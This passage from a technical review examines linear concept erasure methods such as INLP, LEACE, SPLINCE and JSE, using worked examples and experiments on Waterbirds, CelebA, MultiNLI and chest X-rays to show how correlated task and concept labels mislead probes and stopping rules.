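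How much the second probe can achieve depends on a. The accuracies below follow from the construction, for unregularised probes and unlimited data:

| Shear a | Rounds until the probe's weights are zero | Accuracy of the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 53.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 64.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 62.1% |

The theorem covers a procedure that stops when the weights are exactly zero, but researchers usually stop based on a score. At a = 0.1, a significance test on 1,000 validation examples would miss the second probe's advantage more than a third of the time, and in those cases the researcher would count one round.

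Jin and colleagues tested a score-based rule in a related experiment with finite samples. The probe predicted an angle through its sine and cosine, so each round removed two directions from a four-dimensional representation. A further round counted only if the new probe explained at least 10% of the variance on held-out data and its average error was at most 80 degrees. They ran every setting 20 times and capped the count at eight rounds.

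With 4,000 examples, all 20 runs stopped after one round, both with no shear and with a = 0.25. At a = 0.5 and every larger value tested, all 20 runs went on to at least two rounds. At a = 1, the average was 5.75 rounds, and two runs were still going at the cap. A four-dimensional representation cannot have eleven or twelve independent directions, so these round counts cannot be numbers of dimensions. The difference was less clear with smaller samples. With 1,000 examples, only 15 of the 20 runs at a = 1 reached a second round, and with 500 examples, 9 of 20 did so with no shear.

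The count stays the same under an invertible linear transformation of the features if the whole procedure changes with them, including the probe's regularisation, the tie-breaking rule, and the metric that defines which directions are perpendicular. INLP uses ordinary perpendicularity, so rotating the features doesn't change the count, but stretching or shearing them does. The covariance matrix of the original representations is a metric that adapts automatically. For a binary concept and a least-squares probe, using this metric in the first round of INLP gives exactly the LEACE formula, and no second round is needed.

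Jin and colleagues also compared the two metrics on a continuous target that depends on two dimensions out of eight. With ordinary perpendicularity, erasure took two rounds in the original coordinates and eight after every one of the 200 random transformations that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others. With the covariance metric, it took two rounds every time. This independence from the coordinates is exact only for the plain covariance matrix. Common adjustments that stabilise its estimate, such as shrinking it towards the identity matrix, generally break the independence. The result also doesn't show that covariance is the correct measure of what a concept is.

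The effect also appears in a real network. The researchers took representations of photographs from V-JEPA2, a video model, and edited them to erase information about whether a hand was touching an object. They repeated the erasure after mixing the features with five invertible transformations that stretched some directions ten times as much as others, and trained and tuned new probes each time. Before any erasure, the probes scored 0.822 on the ranking measure with both the original and mixed features. After ten directions were erased, they averaged 0.665 with the original features and 0.776 with the mixed ones, and scored higher with the mixed features in all 25 comparisons. The researchers describe these visual experiments as exploratory.

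In another of their tests, stretching each feature separately raised the score after ten directions from 0.599 to 0.809. Standardising features before training a probe, as many researchers routinely do, stretches them in this way. The number of rounds that brought accuracy to chance on one set of features is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another layer or model, or even for the same features after different preprocessing.

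## Theory: how correlated labels mislead a probe and its validation score

Linear guardedness concerns only the concept label. In most applications the representation is also used for a task, and the task label is often correlated with the concept label, as bird type and background are in Waterbirds. A probe for the concept can then score higher by also using task features, and validation accuracy won't show this if the validation examples have the same correlation.

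A representation of two numbers is enough to show this. Let the concept label c and the task label t each be −1 or +1, equally often, and let them agree in 90% of examples. The representation is

x = (c + n₁, t + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are independent standard normal noise. Since only the first number depends directly on the concept, a clean probe for c would ignore the second.

### The wrong probe scores higher

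Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The clean probe predicts c from the sign of the first number and is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%.

Now take a probe along the difference of class averages. When c = +1, the first number averages 1. The second averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because t is +1 in 90% of these examples and −1 in the rest. The averages for c = −1 are the same with the signs reversed, so the difference points along (1, 0.8). The noise in the score x₁ + 0.8x₂ has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²) ≈ 1.281. The score's mean lies 1.8 on the correct side of zero when the labels agree and 0.2 when they disagree. The accuracy of this mixed probe is therefore

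0.9 Φ(1.8/1.281) + 0.1 Φ(0.2/1.281) ≈ 0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.562 ≈ 88.4%

A researcher who chooses by validation accuracy would pick the mixed probe, and more validation examples would only make that choice more certain. A least-squares probe fitted to these data also mixes the two numbers, weighting them in the ratio 1 to 0.59, and scores 88.7%.

If c and t later become independent, they agree half the time. The mixed probe's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.920 + 0.5 × 0.562, or 74.1%, while the clean probe still scores 84.1%. The two probes are equally accurate when c and t agree in 78% of examples.

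### The wrong edit looks finished

Suppose the researcher now projects out (1, 0.8), which is (0.781, 0.625) when scaled to unit length. The task axis (0, 1) has a component of 0.625 along this direction, so the projection removes 0.625², or 39%, of that axis's squared length. It removes only 61% of the concept axis's squared length.

The projection leaves a single coordinate, proportional to 0.8x₁ − x₂. This equals 0.8c − t plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.281. Among examples with c = +1, it averages −0.2 when the labels agree and 1.8 when they disagree. Weighted 90 to 10, these cancel, so both classes average zero and the concept is linearly guarded. The most accurate threshold predicts c = +1 when the coordinate is negative, and it scores

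0.9 Φ(0.2/1.281) + 0.1 Φ(−1.8/1.281) ≈ 51.4%

The erasure is now finished by the usual stopping rule. On data where the labels are independent, however, a new probe can predict c = +1 when the coordinate is positive and score 0.5 Φ(−0.2/1.281) + 0.5 Φ(1.8/1.281), or 67.9%. The concept was still present, but the contribution from the task had cancelled it on the original data.

Projecting out the concept axis (1, 0) instead leaves t plus noise. No feature of the concept itself remains, but a probe can still predict c with 77.3% accuracy (0.9 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.159) because t usually equals c.

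| Direction removed | Probe for c, labels agree 90% | New probe for c, labels independent | Probe for t, labels agree 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 51.4% | 67.9% | 59.8% |
| (1, 0) | 77.3% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Validation accuracy ranks these two edits in the wrong order if the aim is to remove the concept's own feature and keep the task. A researcher who had removed exactly the right direction would see 77.3% accuracy, conclude that the erasure had failed, and go on to remove the task.

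Let r be the correlation between the labels, measured as the average of c × t. Projecting out the class-mean difference then removes r²/(1 + r²) of the task axis's squared length. That is 1% when the labels agree in 55% of examples and 14% when they agree in 70%.

### Mixing without any gain in accuracy

In the two-number example, the mixed probe is more accurate because the concept's own feature is noisy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use task features even when they add nothing to its accuracy.

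They start from conditions that favor the probe. The representation splits neatly into task features and concept features, where a concept feature is one that changes when the concept in the input changes. The concept features alone allow a linear probe to classify every training example correctly. The network below the probe is frozen, and the probe maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution on such data if training never stops.)

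The last assumption, the spurious correlation, only has to hold for the few examples nearest the boundary of the clean probe, which uses concept features alone. If the task features also separate these examples by concept label, the maximum-margin probe gives the task features some weight. The proof works by tilting the clean probe slightly towards the task features. This moves the nearest examples further from the boundary, and the others remain far enough away that the margin grows.

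Four points show how little correlation this takes. Let the first coordinate be the concept feature and the second the task feature:

- c = +1 at (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- c = −1 at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The clean probe classifies all four points correctly with a margin of 1, set by (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The task feature has the same sign as the concept only at those two points, so the signs are uncorrelated overall. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. Both probes score 100% on validation examples at the same points, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them.

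INLP would now project out the direction (1, 1). The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both land on (0, 0), although they differ in both labels, and no later step can separate them. The other two points land on (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where the concept is still easy to read. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first round of INLP mixes concept and task features, so that removing more of the concept also removes more of the task, and that later projections cannot undo the damage. In the extreme case where the probe relies on task features alone, the first round damages the task features and leaves the concept untouched.

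A second theorem covers adversarial training, which here trains a shared layer to help the task classifier and defeat a concept probe. The desired layer carries no concept features, but there is another layer that carries them, gives the probe exactly the same accuracy, and has a larger margin on the task. Under a further assumption about the examples nearest the boundaries, the overall training objective favours this other layer.

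### Experiments on text

The theorems need separable data and a maximum-margin loss, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these restrictions. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on three real datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another | negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | whether a tweet mentions another user | author's gender |
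| Twitter-AAE | whether a tweet is positive or negative | author's race |

In a fourth, synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. Here the researchers could lengthen or shorten a sentence and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. They made several versions of every dataset, varying the share of examples on which the task and concept labels agreed from 50% upwards.

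To test INLP, they applied it to a task classifier that did not use the concept. They had trained this classifier only on examples with a single concept value, so the concept could not help it predict the task label. An ideal edit would leave its predictions unchanged. Instead, INLP reduced it to random guessing on MultiNLI at every nonzero level of correlation, and to below 60% accuracy on both Twitter datasets. On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.

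These results come from running INLP for many rounds, but researchers can stop earlier. One suggested rule is to stop when task accuracy starts to drop. On the synthetic data with 80% agreement, that happened at the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure, so stopping there would have left the classifier more dependent on the concept.

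The same experiments undermine the inference behind amnesic probing, in which researchers erase a concept with INLP and take a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model had used the concept. In these experiments, accuracy also dropped for classifiers that had never used it.

Adversarial training did little better, although the researchers had chosen its strength to remove as much of the concept as possible. It reduced the classifier's dependence on negation words on MultiNLI but did not eliminate it, and it produced no significant reduction on the other three datasets.

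After adversarial training on MultiNLI, the concept probe's accuracy stayed above 50%, and it was higher when the task and concept labels agreed more often. Kumar and colleagues point out that a complete erasure would also leave accuracy at this level, because the task features still predict the concept as often as the labels agree. Chance accuracy is therefore the wrong target for an edit that preserves the task. Reaching the higher level doesn't prove that the erasure is complete, because an incomplete erasure can produce the same accuracy.

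### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues propose a diagnostic that looks at the examples where the correlation breaks. If most contradictions contain a negation word and most other pairs do not, the minority examples are contradictions without one and other pairs with one. A classifier that relies on negation words will do badly on these. For a classifier f, the spuriousness score is

ψ(f) = |1 − A(f)/A*|

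where A(f) is the accuracy of f on the minority examples and A* is the accuracy there of a clean classifier. If f scores 60% and the clean classifier 80%, then ψ = |1 − 0.75| = 0.25. On the synthetic data, where the researchers could measure dependence on the concept directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that measurement.

The score also works for probes if the two labels are swapped. In the two-number example, the minority examples are the 10% in which c and t disagree. The mixed probe is right on 56.2% of them and the clean probe on 84.1%, so their scores are 0.33 and zero. A researcher who picked the probe with the lower score would choose the clean one, even though validation accuracy on the same data favors the mixed one.

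To estimate A*, the researchers train the clean classifier on examples with a single value of the other label. In the two-number example, a clean probe for c could be trained on the examples with t = +1. But 90% of those have c = +1, so an ordinary probe would tend to predict c = +1 and do badly on the minority unless c was also balanced. Computing the score requires both labels for every example and enough examples in which they disagree. Because the score uses an absolute value, it is also positive for a classifier that does better on the minority than the clean one.

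Besides the score, the paper recommends the test used in its own experiments. The test applies the removal method to a classifier that ignores the concept and checks that the method does not make the classifier depend on the concept.

### How far the theorems reach

The lemma about margins shows that a probe gives task features some weight, but not how much. With a weak correlation, such as the 55% agreement above, the weight may be too small to matter. The theorem about adversarial training shows that a worse layer exists and can score better on the objective, but not that training finds it. In the main INLP experiments, the task classifier stayed frozen while the representation changed. A classifier retrained on the edited representation can adapt to some of the damage.

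Part of the collapse on synthetic data must come from removing too many directions, because accuracy fell to 50% even when the labels were uncorrelated. MultiNLI is stronger evidence that correlation matters, because the classifier there collapsed at every level of correlation except zero.

Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, responded to this criticism in an online discussion. He agreed that the methods rest on correlation and are not causal, and that one can construct cases in which INLP finds a subspace very different from the true one. But he maintained that "the methods are effective in practice", and said that researchers can test how robust the subspace is. He also saw no direct link between this problem and INLP's need to remove many directions, because INLP has to remove many even on its training data. The theory of class averages supports him on that point,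 since INLP can take many rounds even without a task label.

How well the methods work depends on the correlation between the labels and on how the user trains the probes. In the INLP paper's tweet experiment, where the labels were strongly correlated, erasure narrowed the gap between dialects but hurt performance on the task. For the biographies, the same researchers trained each probe within a single profession. The task label is constant there, so features that only distinguish professions don't help the probe. In the two-number example, the difference of class averages among examples with t = +1 is (2, 0), which lies along the concept axis. The successful biography experiments therefore had a safeguard against the failure that Kumar and colleagues describe. A user who trains probes on all the data at once does not have this safeguard.

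### At chance overall, predictable within each task class

After the projection along (1, 0.8), the concept could be predicted only at chance overall because two effects cancelled. They no longer cancel once the task label is known. Among examples with t = +1, the remaining coordinate averages −0.2 when c = +1 and −1.8 when c = −1, so it separates the two concept values quite well.

He et al. distinguish two ways of learning a concept from an edited representation. Imputation means inferring the concept from the task label. For example, a photograph of a waterbird probably has water in the background, and no edit that preserves the kind of bird can prevent that guess. Conditional leakage is whatever the representation reveals about the concept among examples with the same task label.

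Their criterion for conditional leakage is the ranking measure behind probe-to-chance, calculated within each task class and then averaged. A value above 0.5 means that the representation reveals more than the task label does. In the two-number example, the overall and within-class versions give opposite answers for probes as well as for edits:

| | Ranking score for c, overall | Within each task class |
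|---|---|---|
| Clean probe, no edit | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mixed probe, no edit | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Best probe after removing (1, 0.8) | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Best probe after removing (1, 0) | 0.84 | 0.50 |

No linear edit can reach chance in both columns and still keep the task predictable. Suppose that after an edit the two task classes have averages m and −m, and that within each task class the average does not depend on c. Examples with c = +1 then average 0.9m − 0.1m = 0.8m, and examples with c = −1 average −0.8m. These are equal only if m is zero, in which case no linear probe can predict the task. He et al. prove this for any two binary labels that are associated, however weakly. They also show that, even with nonlinear methods, a representation that is fully independent of the concept but still informative about an associated task must reveal the concept within at least one task class.

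If the two labels are not associated, an edit can satisfy both conditions, but passing the overall test does not guarantee that it does. Suppose the labels are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they match. The representation alone then gives no information about the concept, but the representation and the task label together determine it.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, changes what the edit removes. The covariance between representation and concept splits into a part from within the task classes and a part that passes through the task label. In the two-number example,

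(1, 0.8) = (0.36, 0) + (0.64, 0.8)

LEACE removes the direction of the sum. Task-conditional LEACE removes only the directions of the within-class covariances, here the concept axis. With binary labels, it removes at most two directions. Fitting the edit requires both labels, but the user can then apply it to new inputs without knowing either.

### Chest tubes in X-rays

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to hide was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. The two are strongly associated, since 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax and only 11% of those without one do. Ranking images by tube status using the diagnosis alone gives a score of 0.886.

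The researchers edited representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays, and tested how well attackers could predict the tube from them. Each attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| Ranking score | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
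| Tube, within each diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits here. A linear probe on the fitting data performs exactly at chance, as LEACE guarantees, and the overall attack scores 0.804, which is lower than the score from the diagnosis alone. But the within-diagnosis score of 0.771 shows that the edited representations still reveal treatment history.

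But most of that leakage has little to do with the conflict between the two targets. Neither edit is meant to stop nonlinear attackers, and logistic regression scores only 0.606 within diagnoses after LEACE. Part of the linear leakage comes from fitting the edit on one set of images and testing it on another. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same images they tested, logistic regression scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 for the task-conditional version. The leakage that the theorem predicts does occur, but it is small on these images.

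Task-conditional LEACE has about the same within-diagnosis leakage as LEACE, but the linear probe loses 76% less accuracy on pneumothorax. LEACE reduces accuracy so much because it forces the average task score to be equal with and without a tube. In the two-number example, the only score for t that remains is t − 0.8c plus noise, which for the same t is 1.6 lower when the concept is present. On the X-rays, LEACE likewise made a pneumothorax harder for the linear probe to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one. A researcher who compared the two edits by overall predictability of the tube would choose LEACE (0.804, against 0.857 for task-conditional LEACE) and lose the linear accuracy that task-conditional LEACE would have kept, with no measurable reduction in within-diagnosis leakage.

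The advantage of task-conditional LEACE over LEACE depends on a strong association. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes and four networks. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused in comparisons of faces across concept groups. For the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. They had predicted a lower loss over all pairs, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

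The criterion also needs enough examples in every combination of labels. Each test set of X-rays had only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, and the edit estimated one of its 768-dimensional directions from about 100 such images. In that group, logistic regression scored higher after task-conditional LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

The within-class target suits an edit meant to hide only the gender information that the task label does not already reveal. The probe's accuracy should then be compared with chance within each class rather than overall. Overall guardedness is the relevant condition if a linear classifier's average score should not differ between men and women, whatever their professions, and the lost accuracy is a consequence of meeting that condition.

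### Preserving the covariance with the task

A different response keeps the overall target and tries to protect the task while reaching it. The 2025 paper by Holstege and colleagues on linear concept removal introduced this eraser as SPLICE in its June preprint. The version published at the NeurIPS conference calls it SPLINCE, the name that later work uses. The method is an oblique projection, meaning that it does not move points at right angles to the space they land in. It meets two conditions:

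- the edited representation has zero covariance with the concept label
- its covariance with the task label is exactly what it was before

Among all edits that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE changes the representations least. It exists as long as the two covariances do not point in the same direction.

Preserving covariance does not necessarily preserve accuracy. In the two-number example, the covariance with c is (1, 0.8) and the covariance with t is (0.8, 1), and the only edit that meets both conditions is

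x' = (0.8, 1) × (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.36

Dividing by 0.36 restores the covariance with t but also magnifies the noise, raising the variance of the second number from 2 to 15.4. A probe for t scores 59.8%, the same as after the ordinary projection along (1, 0.8), because both edits keep only the coordinate x₂ − 0.8x₁ and differ in how they scale and place it.

The same paper's theorem about refitted linear classifiers applies here, because for a binary concept SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE and mean projection. Any advantage must come from settings the theorem doesn't cover, such as a regularised classifier or frozen later layers that rely on task information being in its original place. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than earlier methods at removing protected attributes with little damage to the task. Their tests included Bias in Bios (the collection of biographies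 used to evaluate INLP and RLACE) and Winobias, a set of sentences for testing whether a model links pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype.

He and colleagues raise two objections to SPLINCE. The first is that it does not escape the conflict between overall and within-class guardedness. SPLINCE achieves overall guardedness and keeps the linear task signal by design, so whenever the labels are associated, it must leave the concept linearly predictable within at least one task class. This objection is decisive for anyone who wants to hide concept information that the task label does not reveal. The second is that, on the X-rays, SPLINCE's results for retrained linear classifiers were within 0.009 of LEACE's. This objection is weaker, because the theorem already predicts almost no difference after retraining, and the comparison does not test SPLINCE inside a frozen network.

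## Controlled experiments: tuning on one distribution and testing on another

In the two-number example, a researcher who relies on validation accuracy removes the wrong direction, because the validation examples have the same correlation between labels as the training examples. Holstege and colleagues (2024) measured how harmful this is. In their main experiments, the concept and task labels agree in up to 90% of the examples used for fitting and tuning, but in only 50% of the test examples.

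### From 90% agreement to 50%

They used one artificial dataset and three real ones:

| Data | Task label | Concept label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | depends on z₂ | depends on z₁ | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,775 | 1,199 | 5,796 |
| CelebA | blond or not | sex | 4,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| MultiNLI | whether the sentences contradict each other | "!!" at the end of the second sentence | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

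Each toy example consists of 20 normally distributed numbers, of which the first two, z₁ and z₂, have a correlation of ρ. The concept label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3z₁)), and the task label depends on z₂ in the same way. In the test data, z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated.

For the real datasets, the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 or BERT on the correlated data, edited the last layer and refitted the task classifier. Their only validation set had the same correlation as the training data. They used it to compare 20 combinations of learning rate and regularisation by a weighted cross-entropy. For INLP, they kept the combination whose first probe best predicted the concept. They chose the settings once, at 90% agreement, and reused them at the other correlations.

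The table gives worst-group test accuracy at the strongest correlation in the main experiments, which is ρ = 0.9 for the toy data and 90% agreement for the other datasets. JSE (joint subspace estimation) is the researchers' own method.

| Data | No edit | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 68.4% | 47.1% | 52.3% | 51.0% | 80.3% |
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
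| CelebA | 55.3% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | 49.7% | 48.1% | 61.2% | 67.6% | 63.4% |

The toy figures are averages over 100 runs, and the others are averages over five. When the training labels were also unrelated, the five columns were within two points of each other on every dataset. The differences in the table therefore come from the correlation.

On the toy data and Waterbirds, RLACE and LEACE did worse than no edit. After LEACE, the Waterbirds classifier still used the background, but in the opposite direction. Without an edit, its accuracy was 98.4% and 92.0% on the two groups where bird and background match, and 77.5% and 72.9% on the two where they don't. After LEACE, it was 61.1% and 78.6% on the matching groups and 91.1% and 95.4% on the others.

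The two-number example shows the same reversal, because LEACE leaves t − 0.8c, in which a matching concept label counts against the correct answer. On the toy data at ρ = 0.9, LEACE leaves z₂ − 0.9z₁, which predicts the task label correctly in about 72% of the uncorrelated test examples. Holstege and colleagues measured 72.35%. A classifier that uses z₂ alone is correct in about 84%. The loss comes from removing everything that predicts the concept in correlated data. Poor tuning and too little data cannot explain it, because LEACE has no settings to tune and the 72% figure is calculated for unlimited data.

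For INLP and RLACE, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of tuning because the researchers did not repeat the comparison with settings chosen on balanced validation data. The table therefore does not show how much accuracy better settings would have recovered.

### Why INLP got worse with more data

Holstege and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the toy data, and INLP did worse with more examples. They attribute this to INLP's stopping rule, which removed directions until the probe's loss was no longer significantly lower than that of a majority-class prediction, according to a t-test at the 5% level.

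Mixing in the task feature made the concept probe more accurate in the two-number example, but it does not on the toy data, because the concept label there depends on z₁ alone. With unlimited data, the best logistic regression for the concept gives z₂ no weight, whatever ρ is, so INLP's first round would remove exactly the right direction.

In the second round, the correlated number z₂ is still in the representation. It alone predicts the concept label better than chance, with about 56% accuracy at ρ = 0.2. If the test detects this, INLP projects out z₂ and the classifier loses the only feature that determines the task.

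With few examples, the test usually fails to detect the small advantage from z₂, because the second probe has to fit weights for 19 directions and errors in those weights hide much of the advantage. By a rough calculation for ρ = 0.2, a test on 400 validation examples would detect it in about one run in nine. With ten times as many training and validation examples, the test would detect it almost every time.

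The reported accuracies fit this account. At ρ = 0.2, INLP's average test accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 83.7% at ρ = 0. The average would be about the same if one run in nine had fallen to 50% and the others had lost nothing. At ρ = 0.9, the average was 55.7%, so most runs must have lost nearly all of the task information.

More validation data makes INLP follow its stopping rule more reliably, but the rule requires removing anything that predicts the concept, which here includes the task feature.

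### A stopping rule that also considers the task

JSE changes both how the search finds directions and when it stops. It fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the concept and one for the task, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It minimises the sum of their losses, so neither label has priority. The nested loops described earlier then collect the directions one at a time.

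A candidate direction v counts as a concept direction only if it passes two tests:

- a logistic regression on the representation's component along v predicts the concept with lower loss than a majority-class prediction
- the component along v predicts the concept with lower loss than it predicts the task

INLP also has the first requirement. The comparison with the task is new, and on the toy data it would protect z₂, which predicts the task label better than it predicts the concept label.

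Both tests give equal weight to the four groups formed by the two labels. For each validation example, let D be the difference between the two losses under comparison. Let D̄_g be the average of D in group g, s_g² its variance there, and n_g the number of examples. The test statistic is

t = [¼ Σ D̄_g − Δ] / √[(1/16) Σ s_g²/n_g]

where the sums run over the four groups. (The paper's appendix prints the denominator without the square root, but its derivation requires one.) Δ is zero in the comparison with the majority class, and by default also in the comparison with the task. At the 5% level and with a large sample, the direction passes if t is below −1.645.

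Weighting the groups equally changes the chance level. In the two-number example, the search under the usual rule runs another round even after the concept axis is removed, because a probe can still predict c from t. That probe is right 84.1% of the time in the groups where the labels agree and 15.9% of the time where they disagree, so its equally weighted accuracy is 50%. Its equally weighted loss is higher than that of a constant prediction, so the search stops under equal weighting, regardless of the number of examples.

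At high correlations on Waterbirds, JSE had lower overall and worst-group accuracy with an ordinary average than with equal weights.

However, reweighting the validation score cannot correct a probe that was fitted on correlated data. Suppose the researcher has instead removed the mixed direction (1, 0.8). The best rule on the correlated data predicts c = +1 when the remaining coordinate is negative. With equal weights, this rule is right only 32.1% of the time, so a researcher following the test would again stop. But the representation still encodes the concept, since the opposite rule would be right 67.9% of the time. To detect it, the researcher would have to use equal weights both to fit the probe and to score it.

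Equal weighting also makes the test less sensitive, because the small groups count as much as the large ones. If both labels are balanced and the losses vary equally within each group, the standard error is about 1.7 times that of an ordinary average when the labels agree in 90% of examples, and 2.3 times when they agree in 95%.

The comparison with the task can be misleading when one label is easier to predict than the other. If backgrounds are easier to recognise than birds, even a direction that represents the bird may predict the background with lower loss than the bird. Δ is meant to correct for this. Its suggested value is the difference in validation loss between the first concept probe and the first task probe. When the toy concept was made much easier to predict than the task, JSE's accuracy fell at ρ = 0.9 with Δ = 0, but not with the suggested Δ.

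### Where JSE falls short

JSE assumes that concept and task directions are perpendicular. Holstege and colleagues tested it on toy data that violated this assumption, with an angle of 75° between the two directions. JSE removed a small part of the task direction and left a small part of the concept direction. It did slightly worse than with perpendicular directions, but still better than the other erasure methods.

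It does worse when the correlation is very strong. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 87.8% at 90% agreement to 83.3% at 95%. On CelebA, it was 80.9% without correlation, 74.4% at 90% agreement and 71.1% at 95%. The researchers suspect the cause is too few examples in which the labels disagree. With 2,000 balanced validation images and 95% agreement, each of the two rare groups has only 50 images.

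On MultiNLI, JSE was no better than the best earlier methods. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, JSE scored 70.9%, LEACE 70.8% and RLACE 66.7%. At 90%, LEACE was about four points ahead of JSE. The classifier was still relying on the exclamation marks after JSE, because it did worst where the labels disagreed, as it had without an edit. After LEACE, it did worst where they agreed. Holstege and colleagues suspect that further training of BERT had made the two sets of features overlap.

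A separate MultiNLI experiment is more favourable to JSE. The researchers trained BERT only on sentence pairs without "!!", so it could not learn to predict labels from the punctuation, and then applied each erasure method. As in the test by Kumar and colleagues, a good edit should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. Only JSE left it unchanged, while the other methods removed more task information as the correlation in their fitting data grew.

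None of these experiments shows how much of JSE's advantage comes from its stopping rule. JSE also finds its directions differently from INLP, and the researchers did not run either method with the other's stopping rule. The toy results are the best evidence that the rule matters, because INLP's first direction in the toy setting would be correct with enough data.

### Choosing settings when the correlation may change

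JSE's tests use both labels to decide when to stop an erasure. The same information can help in choosing a probe. Under several criteria, the clean and mixed probes from the two-number example score as follows:

| Score on validation data | Clean probe | Mixed probe | Probe chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, labels agree 90% | 84.1% | 88.4% | mixed |
| Worst-class accuracy, labels agree 90% | 84.1% | 88.4% | mixed |
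| Average of the four group accuracies | 84.1% | 74.1% | clean |
| Worst-group accuracy | 84.1% | 56.2% | clean |
| Accuracy in a separate environment, labels agree 80% | 84.1% | 84.8% | mixed |
| Accuracy in a separate environment, labels agree 70% | 84.1% | 81.3% | clean |

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the values of the label that the probe predicts, so it doesn't require the other label. A separate environment is a dataset that was collected under different conditions, such as photographs from another region, and that the researcher uses only to choose settings.

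Most experiments comparing these criteria use ordinary classifiers, trained to predict a task label without any erasure. Their results are relevant to choosing a probe, which is also a classifier, but they do not show how well a criterion identifies a good edit.

Worst-group accuracy is the standard selection criterion in research on spurious correlations, and it requires class and group labels for every validation example. Some methods advertised as needing no group labels therefore need them for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy for every method it compares, including those that train without group labels.

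Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, asked how much accuracy researchers lose without such labels. Their benchmark covers 20 training methods and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they used different validation scores to decide when to stop training, and compared the resulting worst-group test accuracy with the best that any stopping point could have given.

| Validation score | Average loss over six datasets (points) | CheXpert | MetaShift |
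|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Worst-class accuracy can be computed without group labels, but most of its advantage probably comes from datasets with unequal classes, such as CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The choice of score made almost no difference on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs and the only one of the six datasets for which Yang and colleagues list a spurious correlation as the sole kind of shift. In the two-number example, where both classes are equally common and equally hard, the wrong probe wins by the same margin on worst-class accuracy as on overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is therefore a poor replacement for group labels when the concept label is balanced.

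They also found that classifiers with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong. A researcher who cares about false alarms would need a criterion other than worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, since it depends on the smallest groups. In the CelebA version with 90% agreement, each rare group has about 100 of the 2,000 validation images. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error in one such group is 4.3 percentage points. If all four groups have that true accuracy, the average of their accuracies has a standard error of 1.6 points, which favors group-balanced accuracy when two settings are close.

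Worst-group accuracy is biased downward because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. On the toy data with ρ = 0, the four groups are equally difficult by construction, yet JSE's average accuracy was 83.7% and its worst-group accuracy was 82.0%. With about 500 test examples per group, the lowest of four equally accurate groups would score about 1.7 points too low by chance, which accounts for the whole difference.

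*ShakyPrepend* (2026) measured how noise affects tuning for methods that learn to predict well in many overlapping groups. With 26,000 training points per run, choosing settings by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance. With 260, it was unreliable and sometimes led to a higher worst-group loss than choosing by overall loss. The paper recommends tuning for the measure that matters in the application when there is enough validation data, and often using overall loss when there isn't. Using overall loss is risky for a strongly correlated concept, because it can lead to choosing the wrong probe however much data there is.

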